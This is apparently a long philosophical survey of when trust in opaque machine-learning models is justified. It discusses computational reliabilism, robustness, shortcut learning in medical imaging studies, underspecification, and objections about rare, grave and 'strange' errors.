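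Computational reliabilism has four sources of evidence that a simulation is reliable. The first is verification, which compares the program with the mathematical model it is supposed to solve, and validation, which compares its results with the world. The second is robustness analysis in Levins's sense, which looks for results that different models share. For instance, two simulations of an epidemic in Italy agreed closely on when infections would peak, although one predicted that 5% to 10% more of the population would be affected. The third is the past successes and failures of the techniques used to build the simulation. The fourth is expert knowledge, which is weak evidence by itself because experts can be idiosyncratic, but counts for more in climate science, where data for validation are scarce.

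Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, extended the view to medicine. They imagine "dose-AI", a system that calculates doses of chemotherapy. Medical staff are justified in believing that a dose is right if dose-AI is reliable, even though nobody can follow its calculations. But that belief does not settle what they should do. If a reliable algorithm detects a raised risk of sepsis in a premature baby, two doctors may both believe it, yet one may give antibiotics at once while the other waits for symptoms because the drugs have side effects.

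Many researchers would rather make algorithms transparent than rely on their track record. One common method uses a second program to show which features, such as the size, shape and colour of a mole, led to an output. Durán and Jongsma object that the doctor then needs a reason to believe that the second program describes the first one correctly, and the second program may be just as opaque.

This objection is weaker than it seems, because computational reliabilism also leaves a chain of justification unfinished. If outside evidence can justify trust in an opaque diagnostic model, it could also justify trust in an opaque program that explains the model. Durán and Jongsma accept transparency as a further source of evidence. At one point they call it necessary, though not sufficient, for establishing reliability, which is hard to reconcile with their claim that computational reliabilism does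 not require it.

Durán's second objection does not depend on a chain of programs. Tracing an output to the functions that produced it shows how it came about, but using those same functions to justify the output would be circular. A doctor may know exactly which pixels led to a diagnosis of pneumonia and still need a reason to think that such pixels indicate pneumonia.

### Three types of evidence

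Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, restated the view for algorithms in general. On this view, a person is justified in believing an output if and only if it comes from a reliable algorithm, meaning one that produces true outputs most of the time. "True" here means adequate for the purpose at hand. Humphreys has objected that some errors are bad enough to count against an algorithm however rare they are. Durán defends the view against him in another 2025 paper, *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms*.

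Durán treats reliability as a propensity, which means that a reliable algorithm *would* usually be right over an appropriate range of cases, including cases that have not come up yet. A track record is therefore evidence of reliability, but reliability is more than a good record. Durán calls the various kinds of evidence "reliability indicators" and sorts them into three types:

1. **Technical performance** includes accuracy and error rates, the way developers collect and handle data, and how well the algorithm copes with a change of domain.
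2. **Computer-based scientific practice** concerns how well the algorithm incorporates expert knowledge and established science.
3. **The social construction of reliability** is the process by which scientists and others test, debate, and accept or reject the algorithm and its outputs.

Durán illustrates them with software from the company BenevolentAI, which researchers used in 2020 to look for existing drugs that might help patients with COVID-19. It picked out baricitinib, an arthritis drug. The software used a search method with a good record on similar problems, which is a technical indicator. It also drew on a map of known relationships between diseases, genes and drugs, which is an indicator of the second type. The debate after the researchers announced the result belongs to the third type. Other scientists warned that baricitinib could weaken patients' defences against other viruses.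 The researchers largely accepted the concern, and further laboratory tests supported their belief in the drug.

An algorithm can do very well on the first type of indicator and fail on the second. In 2016, Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a neural network on more than 1,850 identity photographs to distinguish criminals from non-criminals by their faces. Its area under the curve was 0.954, which is the probability that it gives a randomly chosen "criminal" face a higher score than a randomly chosen "non-criminal" one. Durán misreads this figure as meaning that the network classified about 95% of the faces correctly. A model that gave every face the same score would get only 0.5, so the network could not have got this result by treating every face alike, in the way that a model can be highly accurate by always answering "healthy". Wu and Zhang also retrained the network with randomly assigned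 labels, and its accuracy fell to 48%, which suggests that the original result did not come from overfitting.

Durán nevertheless argues that no one is justified in believing the network's outputs. Who counts as a criminal depends on laws and social conditions, but the network used only facial features and had no connection to research on crime.

The conclusion is sensible, but it fits awkwardly with Durán's definition. If an algorithm is reliable when its outputs are mostly true, and this network's are, a lack of theory cannot make it unreliable. Durán could reply that, as he suspects, the score would fall on a larger and more varied set of faces. He could also say that the labels were wrong for the purpose, since they recorded whether someone was wanted or convicted, not whether they had a criminal nature that might show in the face. Either reply makes the missing science a reason to doubt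 that the outputs are true. Scientific knowledge is then evidence of reliability, and an algorithm could in principle be reliable without it. *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (Ferrario, Facchini and Durán, 2026) describes the indicators this way, as evidence that later findings can defeat.

### Where robustness fits in

Computational reliabilism treats robustness as one piece of evidence among others that an algorithm is reliable. Durán's technical indicators include tolerance to a change of domain and the use of data from outside the training distribution. Ferrario and colleagues add robustness to shifts. No indicator is decisive by itself, and the weight of each depends on the context.

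In the 2018 version, "robustness analysis" meant Weisberg's comparison of different models. Changing the starting conditions of one model was not enough, so testing whether a single diagnostic model still works with a new scanner would not have counted. When Grote and colleagues apply the list to machine learning, they describe the same item as testing a model in heterogeneous settings, which is much closer to robustness as defined here.

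For a reliabilist, a model's lack of robustness matters to the extent that it makes the outputs in actual use less likely to be true. A hospital that knows model B fails on scanner Y can still trust its diagnoses from scanner X, where it is right 99.5% of the time. Durán makes a similar argument about Watson for Oncology, an IBM system that recommended cancer treatments. In South Korea and Denmark, only a fraction of its outputs matched or came close to the judgments of local doctors. Durán concludes that an algorithm may be reliable in one place and not in another, so its failure in one country does not by itself show that it is unreliable elsewhere.

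The propensity view makes this stricter than it sounds. If the hospital is likely to buy more of scanner Y, images from that scanner arguably belong to the "appropriate range of cases", so model B may have been unreliable even while its record was excellent. Durán gives no general rule for choosing the range.

### Does it assume a well-run practice?

Grote and colleagues question the parts of computational reliabilism that depend on people. A history of successful use is good evidence if the users could tell success from failure, and expert approval is good evidence if the experts know how to judge such a model. Both assume that the surrounding practice works well, but machine learning often disrupts the practices it enters. For example, judges and scholars disagree about how far courts should rely on algorithms that estimate the risk of reoffending. Computational reliabilism may therefore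 require the understanding of these models that it is supposed to provide.

The objection is strongest where nobody can check the outputs independently. Doctors can test baricitinib in a clinical trial, and the trial will be informative even if they disagree about the software that suggested the drug. But a judge who keeps a defendant in custody because of a high risk score never finds out whether the defendant would have reoffended if released. The algorithm could be used for years and gain many supporters without producing much evidence that its scores were right.

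Ferrario and colleagues count monitoring, incident reports and the management of software updates among the social indicators, partly in response to the worry that outsiders cannot diagnose an opaque system's errors. This helps if an institution has these in place, but it also shows how much the view relies on well-run institutions. Schmidt and Blatt (2026) move further from Goldman in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, arguing that anyone who uses the view to guide action needs a justification available from their own standpoint, which typically requires institutions to divide up the work of assessment.

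### Instruments or experts?

Duede (2022) argues in *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence* that scientists do not trust deep learning models in the way they trust either instruments or experts.

Duede first argues that test scores alone cannot justify this trust. Training can produce many models with equal scores that behave very differently in use, as models A and B do. Real data also often include many kinds of unusual cases, and a test set will miss some of them. This second point matters to a patient whose own case is unusual, but it is a weaker objection to accuracy scores. Hoeffding's bound holds however the cases are distributed, because each output counts only as right or wrong. If the test cases and the cases in actual use come from the same distribution, unusual cases cannot make overall accuracy much lower than the score unless the test set is unlucky, which is rare.

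A Geiger counter works through a physical process, in which radiation sets off an electrical charge in a gas. People can trust instruments of this kind without understanding them. Galileo improved his telescopes before anyone could properly explain refraction, and alchemists used litmus to detect acids centuries before chemists had the concept of pH. Other instruments, including simulations, carry out a procedure that people designed from principles they understand. According to Duede, a deep learning model belongs in neither group. Its outputs don't come from a direct physical link to the world, and although anyone can inspect the numbers inside it, nobody can say what general rules they amount to or when those rules will fail. Experts differ from all three, because their reliability depends on having good reasons for what they claim.

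Duede concludes that trust in these models can be justified, but that philosophers still have to explain how. The contrast with physical instruments may be too sharp, because a scanner and a diagnostic model together form a causal chain from a patient's lungs to a diagnosis on a screen. The more important difference may be that litmus users had learned where litmus works, while users of a deep learning model often do not know which changes in an image will cause it to make errors.

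Duede's comparison with simulations also shows a weakness in computational reliabilism, which began as an account of simulations. Verification was among its strongest sources of evidence because programmers can compare a simulation with the equations it is supposed to solve, but nobody has equations for what pneumonia looks like on an X-ray. Even if engineers verify that the hospital's software runs model B exactly as its developers trained it, the model will still misdiagnose most images from scanner Y.

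## Accurate medical and image models that were right for the wrong reasons, 2018 to 2021

From 2018 onwards, researchers found real models with weaknesses similar to those of the invented Model B. These models scored well on held-out test data but did worse on images from another hospital, camera or angle. In some cases, the researchers traced the high scores to features unrelated to the disease.

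Only some of these failures show that a model can be reliable without being robust. A model that is often wrong where people use it is unreliable there, so even a reliabilist would not trust it.

### Recognizing the hospital instead of the pneumonia

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) studied 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems: the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, Mount Sinai Hospital and a network in Indiana. Pneumonia was far more common in the Mount Sinai images (34.2%) than in those from NIH (1.2%) or Indiana (1.0%). The researchers trained one neural network on NIH images, one on Mount Sinai images and one on both, and kept the Indiana images for testing.

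The table gives each model's area under the curve (AUC), which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect model.

| Training images | Tested on NIH | Tested on Mount Sinai | Tested on both, pooled | Tested on Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The model trained on both hospitals had an AUC of 0.931 on their pooled test images, higher than on either hospital's images alone. This is possible because the AUC compares pairs of patients, one with pneumonia and one without. In about three-quarters of the pairs from the pooled images, the patient with pneumonia was at Mount Sinai and the one without it was at NIH. A model can rank all of those pairs correctly just by recognizing the hospital. Zech and colleagues calculated that sorting patients by hospital, without using the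 X-rays, gives an AUC of 0.861.

The researchers trained a network to identify the hospital system that an image came from, and it was correct for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai test images. One clue was the metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark left or right, but most other regions were enough on their own to identify the hospital system.

To test whether pneumonia models use this information, Zech and colleagues assembled five groups of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, keeping the overall rate of pneumonia at 5% but varying the rate at each hospital. A stronger link between hospital and disease raised the model's AUC on new images from the same two hospitals, but not on images from Indiana. When the rate was 5% at both hospitals, the AUC was 0.739 on their images and 0.732 on Indiana's. When the rate was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at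 NIH, the AUC was 0.899 on the two hospitals' images and 0.641 on Indiana's.

The jointly trained model's score fell from 0.931 on the two home hospitals' pooled data to 0.815 in Indiana because the pooled score had overstated its accuracy. The model was not worse at diagnosing Indiana's patients, since its score there was still higher than its score on either home hospital alone. When the researchers set it to catch at least 95% of pneumonia cases, it raised false alarms for 77% of the other patients in Indiana, as it did at NIH.

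The models trained at a single hospital are better evidence of brittleness, because each did significantly worse at the other large hospital. Neither did significantly worse in Indiana, but only 39 images there showed pneumonia, too few to detect a modest drop.

A model can also learn a shortcut within one hospital. Mount Sinai used one manufacturer's portable scanners on its wards and another's in the emergency department, and a network could distinguish the two departments' images every time. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%), so a model that used the scanner as a clue would gain some accuracy but lose it if the hospital moved the scanners. Such a model would be reliable but not robust, although Zech and colleagues showed only that the clue was available, not that their pneumonia models used it.

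### Why training favours shortcuts

Training adjusts a model to reduce its errors on labelled examples. The labels give the right answer but not the reason for it, so using any feature that predicts the label will reduce the errors, whether it is a shadow on the lung or a metal token. Developers then usually test the model on held-out images from the same source. The token predicts the label just as well in those images, so using it raises the test score too. The problem appears only on images in which the token no longer predicts the disease.

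A model that relies on a shortcut has found a real pattern, but the pattern holds only within the source of its training images. It therefore does well on held-out images from that source, whereas an overfitted model fails on them straight away.

A small example shows how much a shortcut can improve a model's accuracy. Suppose a hospital tests models on 1,000 images, half of them from ill patients. A model can use a shadow on the lung, which indicates the right answer in 90% of images, or a marker in the corner, which does so in 95%, or both. Within each group of patients, ill and healthy, the two features' errors are independent.

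The marker and the shadow will then agree on 860 images and disagree on 140, of which the marker is right on 95 and the shadow on 45. The best policy is therefore to follow the marker whenever they disagree, which means ignoring the shadow. This marker model scores 95% and a model that uses only the shadow scores 90%, so a developer who chooses by test score will discard the one based on the lungs. At a new hospital where markers have no connection with illness, the shadow model still scores 90%, but the marker model scores 50%.

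As with model B, a larger test set from the same source would not help.

### COVID-19 X-rays from two collections

In early 2020, X-rays of patients with COVID-19 were scarce, and several teams trained models on positive images from one collection and negative images from another. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt such models to find out what they had learned. Their first dataset combined 408 positive images, gathered from scientific papers and websites, with 112,120 negative ones from the NIH Clinical Center. Any feature that distinguished the two collections, such as the style of the lettering, therefore distinguished positive from negative images equally well.

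Their second dataset seemed safer because all of its images came from the Valencia region of Spain. It had 96,270 negative images from one hospital and 1,596 positive images from several others in the regional system. The researchers trained models on each dataset and tested them on held-out images from both.

DeGrave and colleagues report that models trained on the first dataset had an average AUC of 0.992 on new images from that dataset, but 0.76 on the Spanish images. Models trained on the Spanish images scored 0.995 on their own dataset and 0.70 on the other. The researchers describe the first drop as a loss of half the model's predictive performance. That fits if performance is measured as the AUC above 0.5, the score for guessing, because this margin fell from 0.492 to 0.26. It does not mean that the share of correct diagnoses halved.

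The researchers found the same gap with two simpler models, so the model's complexity probably doesn't explain the drop. Differences in labelling probably don't either, because the gap remained when they counted a Spanish image as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19. The original Spanish labels came from laboratory tests, which can be positive when the lungs look normal, whereas images that doctors choose for publication tend to show clear signs of disease.

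They then used saliency maps, which show how much each pixel contributed to a model's output, to find the features the models relied on. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted left-right markers, arrows that authors had drawn on published images, the edges of the picture, and the diaphragm, which radiologists do not normally use to diagnose COVID-19. In the map for one positive image, the brightest areas were the two bottom corners.

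The researchers also trained another kind of network to turn negative images into convincing positive ones, and vice versa. It changed the cloudiness of the lungs, as a radiologist would expect, but it also added and removed markers and altered the image borders. The diagnostic models reliably classified the altered images as the opposite of the originals.

Neither method directly shows how much a marker matters, so DeGrave and colleagues edited some images by hand. They swapped the markers between a positive and a negative image, and in another negative image they moved the patient's shoulders to the top corners, where shoulders tended to be in positive images. The model outputs a log-odds score, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is its predicted probability of COVID-19. The table converts these scores to probabilities.

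| Edit | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|
| Negative image gets the positive image's marker | About 1 in a million | About 50% |
| Negative image has its shoulders moved up | About 1 in 76,000 | About 1 in 120 |
| Positive image gets the negative image's marker | 99.995% | 98.8% |

For comparison, the researchers swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. Very few had as large an effect as the markers, and in the positive image none did. Swapping a marker alone could therefore move the model from near certainty to roughly even odds, though none of these edits quite reversed a diagnosis. The experiment also partly answers Durán and Jongsma's objection that a doctor needs a reason to believe a program that explains a model, because it tested on the model itself what the saliency maps had suggested, that markers mattered.

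**Some shortcuts work in other hospitals too.** DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could identify a patient's sex, and whether the X-rays had passed through the body from front to back or back to front, with AUCs of about 0.95 or more even on the unfamiliar dataset. If either feature correlates with COVID-19 in both datasets, a model can use it to score well in both, so even the 0.76 may overstate how well the models detected the disease. The researchers conclude that only a minority of the performance came from real signs of COVID-19, but they inferred this and did not measure how much of the remaining score came from shortcuts.

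Zech and colleagues had described how a model meant to detect a collapsed lung could instead learn to detect the chest tube used to treat it. Such a model might do well in every hospital that treats the condition this way and still miss the untreated patients who most need a diagnosis. A test in a new hospital would not reveal this unless it scored untreated patients separately.

The COVID-19 models are a poor example of reliability without robustness, because their near-perfect scores came from a mix of images that no hospital has, with every positive image from one collection and every negative image from another. They did badly on the other dataset, so a reliabilist would also have rejected them there. Whether a doctor could know anything from one of their correct outputs is a separate question. DeGrave told the University of Washington's Allen School (2021) that clinical use of such models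 was probably "rare or nonexistent", although multiple hospitals had installed at least one of them, COVID-Net, for unclear purposes.

### Familiar objects in unfamiliar poses

A model can be brittle even without a misleading marker in its training images, because those images leave out many of the ways an object can look. *Strike (with) a Pose* (Alcorn, Li and colleagues, 2018) used detailed 3D computer models of 30 objects relevant to traffic, 20 of them vehicles, to test Inception-v3, a Google network that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories. The network correctly named 83% of the images that showed the objects from common viewpoints.

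The researchers then placed each object at random angles and positions in front of the virtual camera. For the median object, the network correctly classified only 3.09% of the resulting images. Two other networks trained on the same photographs also misclassified nearly all of the poses that Inception-v3 got wrong with high confidence.

This 97% is a share of all possible poses, counted equally, but photographers rarely encounter a school bus upside down. If 99% of the images the network received showed common views and 1% showed random poses, its success rate would be about 82.4%, less than one percentage point below its rate on common views alone. The network would be nearly as reliable as before and still very brittle under rotation. This example fits the distinction much better than the COVID-19 models do, provided that unusual poses could easily occur. Such poses may not matter to someone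 sorting holiday photographs, but a self-driving car may encounter an overturned bus after a crash.

Alcorn and colleagues started from random poses that the network had classified correctly and found that rotating the object by about eight degrees, or shifting it sideways by two pixels, could be enough to cause an error. They also retrained an older network, AlexNet, on the difficult poses. Its error rate on new poses of the same 30 objects fell from 99.67% to 6.7%, but on seven different objects of the same types it fell only from 99.81% to 89.2%. Most of the improvement did not extend to a different bus or taxi.

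### Equal test scores, different models

In the two-feature example, the marker was right more often than the shadow, so choosing by test score meant choosing the shortcut. Now suppose the marker is right in only 90% of images, the same as the shadow. The features disagree on 180 of the 1,000 images, and each is right on 90 of those. A model that follows the marker and a model that follows the shadow both score 90%, so the developer cannot choose between them by overall score. At the new hospital, the model that follows the shadow still scores 90%, but the model that follows the marker scores 50%.

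D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many different models with equally good test scores. They contrast this with a structural failure, in which the best possible test score requires the shortcut, as in the first version of the example. One real case they mention is a model for diagnosing skin lesions that relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious ones. In a structural failure, avoiding the shortcut lowers accuracy somewhat on the original source, but in an underspecified problem a developer may be able to avoid it without losing any accuracy there.

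Underspecification also affects much simpler models. In a standard model of an epidemic, β is the rate at which an infected person infects others, and D is the average number of days a person stays infectious. Early on, infections grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D, so early data can be used to estimate this difference but not β and D separately. The rate is 0.1 per day if β is 0.3 and D is 5, and also if β is 0.15 and D is 20. Both versions fit the first weeks equally well. But if nobody is immune at the start, the first predicts a peak with about 6% of the population infected at once, and the second predicts about 30%.

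D'Amour and colleagues looked for the same problem in neural networks by training 50 copies of an image classifier on the same photographs. The copies differed only in their random seed, the number that sets the random elements of training, such as a network's starting values. All scored close to 75.9% on the standard test, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points.

The researchers then gave the networks stress tests, which use inputs chosen to reveal weaknesses that an ordinary test misses. On heavily pixelated versions of the test photographs, the networks averaged 19.7% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 2.4 percentage points, about 24 times that on the standard test. A network's accuracy on the standard test hardly predicted its accuracy on the pixelated images.

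Underspecification explains this variation but not the much larger drop in average accuracy, from 75.9% to 19.7%, which affected all the copies. Choosing the best of the 50 would have recovered only a few of the 56 points lost on pixelated images.

The medical version of the experiment is closer to the hospital's choice between models A and B. The researchers trained ten networks to detect diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease caused by diabetes, from photographs of the retina. The networks differed only in the random starting values for the last stage of training. Their AUCs varied more on images from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the standard test. There were fewer images from that camera, but this was unlikely to explain the extra variation.

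Two of the ten networks gave probabilities that matched the real frequency of disease about equally closely on all four familiar camera types, but they behaved quite differently on the fifth. A clinic with only the familiar cameras could have found both equally reliable. If it might easily buy the fifth type, it would have had good reason to prefer one of the networks, but it could not have learned which from the standard test.

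The same code and data can produce one network that works well with a new camera and another that works less well. This makes a training method's record, one of the sources of evidence in computational reliabilism, harder to rely on. Evidence about the method therefore has to be combined with stress tests of the particular network the clinic will use.

### An eye-disease model that gave no answer

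Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, studied what happened when a model for detecting diabetic eye disease was used in ordinary clinics. They observed and interviewed nurses at eleven clinics in Thailand. The nurses had been photographing patients' eyes and sending the images to a specialist, who often took one or two weeks to reply. The model could give a result on the spot.

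The system's developers had trained it on high-quality images and designed it to reject any below a certain standard. The nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light, and the system rejected more than a fifth of the images, according to *MIT Technology Review*. Staff told patients with rejected images to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, even when the nurse believed the image showed no disease. Slow internet connections caused further delays, and one nurse reported screening only ten patients in two hours.

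The failure in this study differed from those in the X-ray experiments, although people often mention them together. A rejected image produces no diagnosis, so it does not lower the share of the model's diagnoses that are correct. The rejections may even have kept that share high by removing the images the model was most likely to get wrong. But the model was less useful because many patients got no diagnosis. A hospital could protect itself from model B in the same way by rejecting every image from scanner Y, but once half of its images came from that scanner, half of its patients would have to be diagnosed another way.

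Other evidence from Thailand suggests that such a system can be reliable in use. *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022) evaluated one at nine primary care sites in the national screening programme, with 7,651 patients in the analysis. The system was 94.7% accurate at detecting sight-threatening disease, against 93.5% for the retina specialists who checked the images, a difference that could easily be chance. It found 91.4% of the cases, compared with the specialists' 84.8%. The trial measured performance under the conditions at those sites and did not test the system with a new camera.

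### Shortcuts after 2021

Later researchers built tools to find shortcuts before anyone trains a diagnostic model. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) describes "shortcut detectives", networks that each respond to one feature, such as how sharp an image is. If a detective can separate a dataset's positive images from its negative ones, a diagnostic model could use that feature as a shortcut. Tests with the detectives showed that sharpness and contrast were shortcuts in COVIDx, an early public collection of COVID-19 X-rays, but not in three collections curated by medical professionals. This is encouraging, although a dataset that passes these two checks could still contain other shortcuts, such as a telltale marker or a difference in posture.

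The problem persisted in 2025. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* names shortcut learning as a major reason why a review one year into the pandemic found no clinically viable radiology models for COVID-19. It adds that shortcuts are not confined to that disease or to certain types of network, and that more data do not necessarily help. These statements draw on earlier studies rather than a new experiment, and they don't show whether more accurate models rely less on shortcuts. The paper itself contributes tools that check large collections of X-rays and select images for a person to review.

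The two-feature example shows why the source of extra data matters more than the amount. Another million images from the first hospital would contain the same misleading marker, so training would favor the same model. Adding images from hospitals where the marker is unrelated to illness would weaken its link with the label, and with enough of them the shadow would predict the label better than the marker.

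## Rare but grave errors: Humphreys's objection of 2020 and the reliabilist reply of 2025

The COVID-19 models made so many errors on unfamiliar images that counting them would have been enough to show the models shouldn't be trusted. An error count would not expose a model that is almost never wrong but occasionally makes a terrible mistake. In a recorded talk in 2020, the philosopher Paul Humphreys argued that one such mistake can disqualify an algorithm as a source of knowledge, however good its record.

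### Humphreys's objection

Humphreys started from a reliabilist definition, which Durán quotes. Under this definition, an instrument provides a basis for knowing a fact if it accurately represents that fact, or something that entails it, and a reliable process produced the representation. Humphreys objected that a high proportion of accurate outputs is not enough. A "statistically insignificant but serious error" is too rare to change the success rate noticeably but so wrong that it undermines the belief that the source knows what it is talking about.

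In *Learning to Live with Strange Error* (2023), Rathkopf and Heinrichs retell Humphreys's own example of Roger, a man who sorts photographs and nearly always recognizes a cube. When he gets one wrong, he calls it something like a hippopotamus. Humphreys thought a mistake like this should shake our confidence in Roger's other beliefs about cubes. He died in 2022 without publishing the paper behind the talk.

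Durán illustrates the objection with an algorithm that identifies crime suspects by their faces. Suppose it has made 100,000 identifications and only one was wrong, but that one placed an innocent person at a crime scene. Its success rate is 99.999%, so someone who only counts errors would still call it reliable, but on Humphreys's view the single misidentification is reason enough to stop doing so. Durán notes that forensic experts can tolerate rare errors while other evidence, such as DNA, is likely to expose them. The problem becomes pressing when investigators treat the algorithm's output as evidence in its own right.

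The errors in the two examples are serious in different ways. Roger's answer is very far from the truth but harms nobody. The police algorithm may have confused two people who look alike, a small mistake with a terrible result. According to Durán, Humphreys did not explain how to tell a serious error from an ordinary one. Durán leaves that distinction to the relevant community and says that moral features do not necessarily define serious errors, although his own example is persuasive largely because of what happens to the suspect.

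A reliabilist can explain why an error like Roger's matters by treating it as evidence about how he reaches his answers. Suppose a hospital thinks there is a 95% chance that its model diagnoses pneumonia from the lungs and a 5% chance that it relies on a mark in the corner of the image. Someone then submits a knee X-ray by mistake, and the model outputs "pneumonia". If this output is 100 times as likely from a model that relies on the mark as from one that uses the lungs, the probability that the hospital's model relies on the mark rises from 5% to about 84%. The model's record has barely changed, but the hospital now has good reason to expect errors wherever the mark is misleading.

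This explanation does not cover the police algorithm if its one error was an ordinary confusion between similar faces, because the users would learn little new about the process from such an error.

### Durán's reply

Durán answers the objection from within computational reliabilism, which bases trust on outside indicators that an algorithm is reliable. He argues that a grave error occurs when one of these indicators is inadequate, incorrect or missing. Users should find out which, he says, and then suspend, revise or override their assessment of the algorithm instead of permanently withdrawing their trust.

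An inadequate indicator supports trust only under certain conditions. A face-recognition method that measures the distances between eyes, nose, mouth and jaw may work well until people wear surgical masks. Users should then suspend their trust until the masks come off or developers find a method that works on covered faces. Durán compares this to eyesight, which may be reliable for recognizing barns on a clear day but not in fog.

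An **incorrect** indicator is the wrong kind of evidence. Durán's example is the high accuracy of Wu and Zhang's "criminal" face network, which had no science behind it. If using a better available indicator would stop someone believing the output, they have to revise their assessment.

Durán illustrates a missing indicator with NarxCare, software that flags patients who may be misusing prescription drugs. It wrongly flagged a woman named Kathryn because her pets' prescriptions were in her name. Nobody had checked whether the software could distinguish an owner's drugs from a pet's. Technical tests are unlikely to find a problem that nobody has thought of, so Durán relies on doctors and other experts to scrutinize critical outputs. If they confirm that the software is otherwise reliable, their judgment can override the reasons to stop trusting it.

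All this applies to systematic errors. Durán treats a random error, such as a one-off computing fault, as "epistemic bad luck" that does not reduce the algorithm's reliability. To tell the two apart, he proposes running the algorithm again under similar conditions. If the same grave error recurs, it is probably systematic.

The test works poorly for many trained models. An image classifier normally gives the same output for the same image, so nearly all of its errors will count as systematic. A model that chooses its answers partly at random has the opposite problem. If it makes a grave error on some question in 1% of runs, a second run will avoid the error 99 times in 100, and users will put the error down to bad luck, even though the 1% chance of making it is a stable feature of the model.

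### Ariane 5

Durán's main historical example is the first flight of the European rocket Ariane 5, on 4 June 1996. According to the Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), the rocket veered off course and broke up about 40 seconds after the start of the flight sequence, at an altitude of about 3,700 metres.

The fault was in the inertial reference system, which tracks where the rocket is heading. Engineers had reused its software from Ariane 4. One function converted a 64-bit number into a 16-bit signed integer, which cannot hold a value above 32,767. The number depended on the rocket's horizontal velocity, which was much higher early in the flight than on Ariane 4, so the conversion failed and the system shut down. According to BTW Media, Ariane 5 did not need this function after lift-off.

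Durán counts the software's success on Ariane 4 and in tests for Ariane 5 as a good record, and calls the explosion statistically insignificant. This is doubtful, because the software had a long record on Ariane 4's flight path but almost none on Ariane 5's. This Day in Aviation's *4 June 1996, 12:34:38 UTC, T + 00:00:39* quotes the Inquiry Board's finding that reviews and tests had not adequately examined the inertial system. According to BTW Media, the relevant tests used simulated outputs instead of the real units.

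The software failed on its first real flight on Ariane 5, and would presumably have failed on every similar one. The explosion was therefore a result of distribution shift, like model B's errors after the hospital bought new scanners, and is a weak example of a rare error. A reliabilist who counts success over Ariane 5 flights can say that the software was never reliable for that rocket, although nobody knew this before the launch.

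Durán's three responses also come too late here. Engineers who suspend or revise their trust after the explosion can protect only the next rocket. To save the one that exploded, someone had to ask before launch whether the software would still work at the higher velocity, which is a question about robustness.

### Does the reply save reliabilism?

The reply works for errors caused by changed conditions, but it relies heavily on robustness. Durán says that an indicator supports trust in a new context only if the methods and standards behind it are reliable there too. In the terms used here, this requires the algorithm to be robust to the change. Computational reliabilism normally treats robustness as one piece of evidence among others, but the reply makes it close to a requirement, because users must suspend their trust whenever the old conditions no longer hold, even if all the other evidence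 is good.

A reliabilist can accept this if robustness just means reliability over the conditions that users will meet. Even then, the reliabilist concedes that a good record under past conditions is not enough.

An error in familiar conditions is a harder case. Suppose nobody was wearing a mask, the police algorithm used a sound method, and it still picked out the wrong person once in 100,000 identifications. Durán could say that an indicator was missing, because some further check would have caught the mistake, but that is true of almost any error. When a reviewer pointed out that ordinary errors can also result from faulty indicators, Durán agreed in principle and replied that an algorithm can still have a good record if such errors are rare enough. Faulty indicators therefore do not explain why a grave error should count more than an ordinary one.

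Durán also asks whether Humphreys is demanding certainty, which no theory of knowledge can provide. This is a fair challenge to the idea that a single grave error is always enough to make a model untrustworthy. But it leaves open the more moderate view that grave errors should count for more than other errors, perhaps because of the kind of errors they are or because of their consequences.

### Strange errors

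Rathkopf and Heinrichs argue that the nature of an error matters as well as its frequency. They imagine an oncologist who judges correctly in 950 of 1,000 cases and a model that does so in 990. The two disagree about whether a patient is eligible for chemotherapy. If only the share of true outputs matters, the model's answer is better justified. Rathkopf and Heinrichs reply that these figures leave out what kinds of errors each makes. People seldom have to think about this with a human expert, because they make similar mistakes themselves and know roughly what to expect, but they have no such familiarity with a model's mistakes.

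An error is "strange", in their sense, if it results from a change in the input that people would not notice or would consider irrelevant, and if it would strike them as radically wrong if they knew the right answer. In a famous adversarial example, researchers altered a photograph of a panda so slightly that it looked the same, and a network labelled it a gibbon with 99% confidence. Strange errors can also happen without tampering. ImageNet-A, for example, is a collection of natural photographs that cause radical errors in a standard network.

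Users cannot anticipate these errors. The causes look irrelevant, so nobody can tell by looking which inputs are risky. The wrong answers are also hard to guess, because a model may not group similar things as people do. Someone who fails to recognize an elephant might call it a hippopotamus, but a model might rank "hippopotamus" as the second most likely label for a cube.

A model can make radical errors only if it has many possible answers to choose from. Rathkopf and Heinrichs doubt that a yes-or-no diagnosis can be radically wrong, so the hospital's models A and B may be incapable of strange errors. But a model that chooses among hundreds of neurological diseases could mistake a brain tumour for meningitis.

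A strange error is often easy to catch when people can see the right answer. Anyone looking at a photograph of a cube will reject the label "hippopotamus". But nobody can tell by looking whether a patient is eligible for chemotherapy, so a strange error there may look like any other output.

Measuring robustness does not by itself solve the problem. Rathkopf and Heinrichs point out that both reliability and robustness, as developers usually measure them, are ways of counting errors. A model could keep a success rate of 99% under every change its developers try and still be wildly wrong in the remaining 1% of cases.

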